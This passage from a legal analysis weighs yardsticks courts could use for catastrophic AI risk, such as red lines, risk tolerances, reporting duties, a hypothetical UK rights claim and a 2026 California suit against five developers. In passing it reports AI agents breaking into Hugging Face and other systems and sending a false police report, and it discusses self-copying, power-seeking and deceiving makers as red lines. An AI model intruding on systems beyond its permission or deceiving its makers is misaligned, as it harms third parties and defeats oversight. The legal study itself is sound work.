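The measurements are also less reliable than they look. The UK AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that a model's measured ability changes with how much computation a test lets it use. A developer that caps the computation could therefore report that a model is below a threshold when it is not. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* adds that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound, which is difficult once models pass nearly every test. A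 more basic problem, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no scale of AI ability has equal steps as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can say that one model is twice as far past a threshold as another.

### Red lines

A red line is something no AI system may do, or be able to do, whatever the benefits. Scientists from China and Western countries proposed five at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing organised by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The five were an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving its makers about any of these. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they look set to miss.

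These proposals are independent of governments and clearly about harm. An order based on one might read: *The state must not allow anyone to operate a system that can copy itself without human approval.* A court would not have to estimate a probability or divide any effort among countries.

The scientists in Beijing proposed that no system should be *able* to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. This is difficult to apply because it covers what a system can do, not only how it is used. Models now take over hardened test networks without human help, so on a literal reading some existing products may already have crossed the line. A judge would then have to ban them or read the line more narrowly, for example as a ban on operating them without safeguards. The Beijing statement also does not specify how much help with weapons is too much. Unlike the range in *Urgenda*, these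 lines have no endorsement from governments. The Seoul ministers listed very similar dangers but promised only to look for thresholds.

California may come closer to an enforceable version. In November 2026 a state report recommended giving the authorities the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). If legislators adopt these recommendations, someone other than the developer will have to set the cap.

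### Borrowing a limit from other dangerous industries

Regulators of older technologies have put numbers on acceptable risk. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

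Suppose a judge ruled that the government may not expose any member of the public to a yearly risk of death from AI above 1 in 10,000. In theory, this limit is the best candidate because it is definite, independent and directly about harm. To apply it, the judge would need an estimate of the risk. The table uses median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, spread evenly over the years to 2100.

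| Who made the forecast | Forecast by 2100 | Yearly risk | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists (extinction from AI) | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | About 4 times the limit | About 390 times |
| Superforecasters (extinction from AI) | 0.4% | 1 in 20,000 | About half the limit | About 50 times |
| Sceptics in the smaller project (existential catastrophe from AI) | 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 | About a sixth of the limit | About 16 times |

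Whether the risk exceeds the upper limit depends on which forecasters the judge believes. But even the sceptics' figure is well above the lower limit of 1 in a million, so under the British approach someone would have to show that further precautions were not reasonably practicable. A claimant could use this to put the burden of justification on the government without proving which group of forecasters is right.

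The argument would still be fragile. The AI figures are opinions, and people are bad at distinguishing a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance when the event has never happened. The forecasts also assume some unstated amount of regulation. The British limits are for risks to one person at a time, while the feared AI disaster would kill a great many people at once.

The Health and Safety Executive does have a separate limit for disasters at a single industrial site, where it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 has a similar casualty threshold, defining catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. But the Californian law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and sets no probability. In *Kalkar*,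 the German judges also declined to set a maximum probability, although reactor engineers could estimate the probability of an accident far better than anyone can for AI.

### Duties to publish, report and submit to audit

The remaining candidates regulate how developers deal with risk but set no limit on how much risk they may take. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own practices because they have most of the expertise, and the government can check their claims.

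| Rules | Main duties | Who decides what risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Mostly the developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Mostly the developer |
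| EU code of practice (2025, voluntary) | Assess systemic risks, set criteria for accepting them, and hold back models that fail | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision |

The EU code is voluntary, but it has some legal effect because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

These rules bind developers, but they also matter in a case against a government. A state without such a law must explain why, and a state that has one can fail to enforce it. If it fails, a judge could write: *The authority received the developer's safety framework and never checked whether the developer was following it.* That finding involves no disputed science and resembles the English rulings on carbon plans. The duty to follow a published framework also gives a company's own capability threshold legal consequences, although in California only the Attorney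 General can seek penalties for a breach.

A developer can satisfy all these duties and still release a dangerous model. Regular reports and a clean audit show that the developer followed its procedures, but not that the procedures were strict enough.

The duties can also fail to cover the events they were created for. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Near misses can therefore go unreported, although they are the best evidence available before a catastrophe.

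The November recommendations in California would expand incident reporting. They would also have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all developers, with independent testing both during training and before release. A court could then measure compliance against those standards.

### Which candidate suits which task

The ranking below is a judgement of how useful each candidate would be to a court today, where 1 is the most useful. It would change if governments adopted red lines or agreed on thresholds.

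| Yardstick | Definite? | Independent of the state? | Tied to harm? | Showing the risk is real | Setting the minimum | Wording an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State's own promise | Partly | No | Yes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison with other states | Partly | Yes | Weakly | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Training computation | Yes | Yes | Weakly | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Developers' capability thresholds | Partly | Yes, but not of the industry | Partly | 2 | 6 | 5 |
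| Red lines | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Limits on tolerable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody can measure the risk | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Procedural duties | Yes | Only if another state wrote them | Indirectly | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The state's own promise is the most useful for showing that the risk is real, because it is an admission and a court can rely on it without choosing between experts. A developer's announcement that it has reached a dangerous threshold is nearly as useful, since companies rarely gain from admitting such things, though Anthropic's was in a document meant to attract investors, who might read faster research as good news. The amount of computation is the least useful because a large number of operations is not evidence of danger.

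Defining a minimum standard is the hardest task. Procedural duties are the best candidate, mainly because the alternatives are worse. They would let a court rule against a state that has no system for finding out what its developers are doing, but a state with a careful system and a high tolerance for risk would pass. Comparison with other states has the same limitation. Only red lines and limits on tolerable risk could show that a diligent government was accepting too much danger. However, governments have not endorsed the red lines, and there is no reliable estimate of the risk to compare with the limits.

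Computation is most useful in a court order, which has to specify whom it covers. A court could order a government to obtain, within six months, independent safety assessments from every developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. To address the problem Kaplan's figures exposed, the order could cover all of those developers' advanced models, including those trained with less computation. The government could comply before anyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe, and the assessments would give the next court more evidence.

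## Could a rights claim over AI risk succeed without an agreed figure?

Nobody appears to have sued a state yet for violating human rights by doing too little about catastrophic AI risk. Druzin and colleagues, who teach law in Hong Kong, make the fullest argument that such a claim could succeed. They concede that scientists do not agree on the probability of human extinction from AI, but argue that states must act anyway.

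### From a non-zero risk to a duty to regulate

Their argument has five steps:

1. Experts disagree about the threat of extinction but generally accept that the risk is above zero.
2. The precautionary principle therefore applies, so a state may not wait for scientific certainty.
3. The principle applies beyond the environment, and it can oblige a state to act as well as permit it to.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including those that private companies create.
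5. States must therefore keep assessing the danger and have laws in place to control it.

Several rulings that Druzin and colleagues cite set a higher threshold than a risk above zero. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal held that a state's duty of care applies where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". EU judges have referred to "serious scientific information" about a risk. The risk from AI could probably meet these tests, since two international groups of experts have described how people might lose control of AI. A claimant would do better to rely on these tests than on "above zero", which the collider claim would also meet.

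The third step is disputable. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that the precautionary principle, as a general rule of international law, covers only the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. Druzin and colleagues cite both but respond that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety apply precaution to public health.

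It is also unclear how far precaution obliges a state to act. Some of the EU judgments that Druzin and colleagues cite for such a duty came in cases brought by companies fighting a restriction. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), for example, a British seller of e-cigarettes challenged EU rules on its products. The judges said the legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information, but it had already acted, so the judgment is weaker support for making a reluctant government regulate.

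There is good authority that a state's duty to protect life covers threats from private companies and natural hazards. In *Budayeva* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect a town from mudslides. It is harder to show that the duty covers a threat that is uncertain and distant. Druzin and colleagues cite the Torres Strait Islanders' case, but most members of the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation of the right to life there, partly because the danger was still years away. They also cite European rulings on an explosion at a waste tip and a flood from a reservoir, but the court made those rulings after the harm had happened.

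### Does the duty set a minimum?

Druzin and colleagues take the content of the duty mainly from *Budayeva*. A state must have a legal framework that covers a dangerous activity's "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" and makes those involved take practical steps to protect the people at risk. A state that lets anyone train and release any model without telling the authorities would fail this duty even if it had taken some other action on AI risk, and a judge could find the breach without knowing the probability of catastrophe.

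However, neither the duty nor the five steps can determine how strict the licensing must be, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later research. Suppose a government can choose between annual reports, compulsory tests before release, a cap on the most capable models and a complete ban. The first three leave some risk of extinction, and so does a ban while other countries keep building AI. No state could ever comply with a duty to eliminate the risk, so if compliance is to be possible, a judge needs another source to decide how much risk may remain.

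Druzin and colleagues suggest one rule that would set a definite minimum. Developers would have to understand a product's potential harm fully before selling it. Nobody can currently guarantee that advanced AI is safe, so a court that applied this rule strictly would have to keep new models off the market. But they accept that shifting the burden of proof like this lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to read precaution as shifting that burden in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

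### Certain benefits against a disputed catastrophe

The American law professor John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He argues that AI's benefits are certain and there is no consensus that the danger exists, so regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a Washington think tank, warned in 2019 that precautionary rules based on exaggerated fears would slow growth and innovation.

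McGinnis draws on Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for criticising the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for this kind of case. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. Under this principle, regulators should leave a large margin of safety and look for the cheapest way to achieve it, but they need not first show that the benefits exceed the costs.

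On this view, the lack of an agreed figure helps the claimant, because a judge who regarded the existing forecasts of extinction as opinions that nobody can check could apply Sunstein's exception. If the judge treated them as real probabilities instead, the court would have to go back to weighing costs against benefits, where McGinnis has a stronger case.

This is a good answer to McGinnis's use of Sunstein, but it is weaker as a legal argument, because Sunstein was advising regulators and did not claim that courts could enforce the principle. It also works best if only one option could end in catastrophe. McGinnis could reply that advanced AI might help stop a pandemic, so delaying it also carries a catastrophic risk of unknown probability.

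Recent events have made it harder to argue that governments should wait for evidence. In 2024 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said a Californian AI safety bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. One breach is little evidence about the risk of extinction, but a government can no longer call loss of control purely imaginary.

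### Newer support and a warning

On 7 September 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He asked the countries that host AI development to agree on things the technology must never do (The Next Web, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent checks (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*). A speech does not create a legal duty, but those governments will now find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

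Druzin and colleagues quote Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of the UN committee's General Comment 36 on the right to life, as saying that ignoring the causes of a violation would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". But Shany is more cautious than they are. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), Shany warns against relying too much on judges and expert bodies to stretch existing treaties, and against overloading rights that were created for other purposes. Many of AI's harms are dispersed and hard to see, so Shany considers enforcement through individual victims "largely ineffective" against them. Shany recommends informal standards for now, which could lead to an international AI bill of human rights.

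Shany was writing about AI in general, but the warning applies with more force to extinction. A court could avoid stretching the right to life very far by treating AI development as another dangerous industry that the state must supervise. The problem with victims is harder to solve, because no one would be a victim of extinction until it was too late to sue.

### An invented claim against the United Kingdom

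Britain is a good place to test the argument. It is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the government's AI Security Institute tests leading models. Suppose that when the case begins, no British law requires developers to get a licence or submit to tests, and the institute depends on their cooperation. Ministers have never said which test result would be unacceptable.

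The claimants are an association whose members fear an AI catastrophe and a kidney patient whose dialysis depends on a hospital's computer network. They could ask for a cap that bars anyone in Britain from training a model more capable than today's best until scientists know how to control it. Or they could ask the government to assess the risk, set its own thresholds for unacceptable danger and publish them. The table gives the likely result at each stage.

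| Stage | Cap on development | Assessment and published thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Doubtful for the association; better for the patient, on a narrower claim | The same |
| State knowledge | Survives | Survives |
| Causation | Doubtful, because foreign developers could fill the gap | Survives |
| Minimum required | Fails | Survives, unless Britain shows that it already does enough |
| Remedy | Fails in British courts; unlikely in Strasbourg | Survives, though ministers might set lax thresholds |

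**Standing.** British courts apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998, which allows only a "victim" in the Convention's sense to rely on it. The association would need the generous rule from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which the European court has so far confined to climate change. It could argue that AI, like climate change, threatens everyone, including people not yet born, and that individuals cannot protect themselves alone. The government would answer that states have accepted the science of climate change and signed treaties about it, but have not done so for AI.

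The patient can explain that an AI-assisted attack could shut down the hospital's network and make her miss her treatment. This is plausible, since a ransomware attack on a pathology company in 2024 disrupted operations and blood tests at several London hospitals. But the more precisely she describes the danger to herself, the more her case becomes one about hospital security. She might win better protection for hospitals without the court considering extinction.

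Britain has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee, so neither claimant could ask the committee to apply the UN covenant's looser test of a "reasonably foreseeable" threat.

The claimants would do best at showing that the state knew of the risk. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Druzin and colleagues record. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit a few weeks later, and its own institute has since seen AI models take over a hardened test network.

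The government could admit all this and still deny that the risk is "real and immediate", as *Osman* requires. It would point out that nobody was defending the test network and that many experts think extinction very unlikely. The claimants should therefore rely mainly on the duty to regulate dangerous activities, which does not depend on an immediate threat to an identified person.

On causation, the European court asks whether reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not whether the harm would have happened anyway. This test helped the claimants in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because every tonne of CO2 that Switzerland avoids reduces warming slightly.

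Whether a British cap would reduce the danger from AI depends on how that danger arises. Suppose six developers, one of them British, each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is about 5.9 percent, and stopping the British developer lowers it to 4.9 percent, which a court might well accept as a real prospect of reducing the danger. If instead the danger comes from whichever developer first builds a certain kind of system, and all six are within months of each other, a British cap would achieve little unless the British developer was in the lead. Google could also train its models abroad. The Dutch judges accepted a similar argument when they found that other traders would replace Shell's sales.

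The demand for an assessment largely avoids this problem. Britain can assess any model that people use there, wherever the developer trained it. The results could also lead to measures that work inside the country, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Druzin and colleagues add that a state must address threats from its own territory to people in other countries. A foreign claimant could rely on that duty against Britain, but it does not make Britain responsible for what California allows. The United States is not bound by the European Convention and does not accept individual complaints under the UN covenant.

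To grant the cap as the minimum required, a judge would have to explain why today's best models are acceptable and slightly better ones are not. No government has endorsed drawing the line there. The precautionary principle might not justify it either, since the Dutch appeal judges refused to use that principle to set a percentage for Shell's emissions cuts, although a state has broader duties than a company. A cap would also delay medical and economic benefits, and the margin of appreciation lets a government give those benefits considerable weight.

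A judge could order a risk assessment without setting a limit on the risk. The European court faulted Switzerland for having no carbon budget or equivalent, but did not say how large the budget should be. The claimants would argue by analogy that a state cannot protect people from a danger without deciding how much of it is too much. The analogy is imperfect because AI risk, unlike CO2, has no unit of measurement, so the thresholds would probably have to describe AI abilities in words, such as disabling a defended hospital network without human help.

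Britain's best defence is that it already does much of this work. Few states test AI models as thoroughly, and the institute publishes many of its results. The claimants would reply that the institute measures what models can do, but nobody in government has decided which results would be unacceptable or how to respond to them. That gap is real, though a cautious judge might leave ministers to fill it. A claim against a state with no testing institute would be much easier to win. A judge would probably let the government withhold technical details, because publishing everything could help attackers.

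A demand for a cap on private companies would fail in Britain even if the judge agreed with everything else. The cap would almost certainly need a new act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act, a public authority can act unlawfully by failing to do something, but not by failing to propose or pass legislation. Judges can declare an existing act incompatible with the Convention, but here the complaint is that there is no act.

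The claimants could then go to the European Court of Human Rights, where gaps in a country's law can count towards a violation, as they did in the case against Switzerland. But the court usually lets the state choose its measures, so even a victory would be unlikely to produce a cap.

Ministers could assess the risk and publish thresholds without new legislation. A British judge could order them to do so or, more cautiously, declare that they had acted unlawfully and let them decide how to respond. The thresholds would not bind developers, but later claimants could rely on them in court. If the government had called a capability unacceptable and its own institute then found that capability in a model on sale, a judge could ask why the government had not acted. The French judges in *Grande-Synthe* similarly held the state to a target it had already adopted.

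Ministers might set thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them, much as Switzerland seems to have based its emissions total on its existing plans.

Slow litigation is a problem for both demands. More than seven years passed between the Swiss association's first request to its government and the judgment in Strasbourg. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it would double at least twelve times during a case that long. The European court can order interim measures, but it reserves them for an imminent risk of irreparable harm and uses them mostly to stop deportations and extraditions.

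The more modest demand is therefore more likely to fail for one of two other reasons than for lack of an agreed figure. A court could find that neither claimant counts as a victim of a danger that affects everyone, or that Britain already does more than most states.

### The California suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued under consumer law rather than human rights law, and no government is a defendant.

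Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) invokes a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which lets a court treat a breach of some other law as an unlawful business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. They object to AI systems that improve themselves, the pursuit of AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, and the release of advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into third parties' computers or escape their makers' control.

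The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the alleged harm as danger to public health and interference with the use of property, such as computer systems. These broad ideas matter most for the objections to self-improving and very intelligent AI, since it is hard to name a statute that forbids building either.

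A private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this test may be easier to meet than the requirement of victim status under the European Convention. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI cases in US federal courts, found that rules on standing and arbitration often ended claims before judges considered harm, but this suit is in a state court, where the rules on standing are different.

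### The companies' own warnings as evidence

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies they are suing. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They quote Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic had told investors that same week that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

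A company cannot easily dismiss a danger that its own chief executive has described. In the British case, the same quotations would show only what the government could have read in the newspapers. But the quotations are poor evidence of the size of the risk. Amodei's figure is for AI's future as a whole, not for any one company's models, and "really, really badly" could mean many things. Altman went on to predict "great companies" in the meantime, so his remark sounds at least partly like a joke.

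Recent incidents give the plaintiffs better evidence. They allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These events have dates and identifiable victims. A judge could order the companies to prevent further intrusions without ruling on the risk of extinction.

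### A freeze, and why this is not a rights claim

The plaintiffs want much more than that, asking the judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. A freeze avoids having to choose a threshold, because no new models would be allowed. The judge would still have to decide whether an update to an old model counts as a new one. The plaintiffs would have to justify stopping every new model, including any that would be safer than those already on sale.

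The defendants had not filed a response by 13 November, and no court had ruled. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026), a later report, mentions no further steps. The companies will probably argue that the legislature should decide. California's judges can decline a claim under this statute if it would draw them into complex economic policy, a concern much like the American worry about manageable standards. The companies can also point to SB 53, which regulates large developers but does not forbid them to build more capable models. The German carmakers similarly relied on an EU regulation that let them keep selling combustion engines.

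In a rights claim, a court asks whether a state took reasonable measures to protect people. The Californian judge must instead decide whether private companies broke the law, so the margin of appreciation does not arise and nobody has to work out one country's share of a global effort. Causation is also somewhat easier to show, because these five companies build many of the world's most capable models, though Chinese developers could carry on. However, Druzin and colleagues accept that international human rights law does not yet bind companies directly. A victory in San Francisco would stop five developers, but it would not establish that California, the United States or any other government has a duty to regulate the rest.

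Another lawsuit takes the opposite position and accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, and in September requested something less drastic than a freeze, an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion is still pending, but OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. A judge could grant Florida's request without finding that every new model is too dangerous to build, and anyone could check whether OpenAI had accepted an outside overseer.
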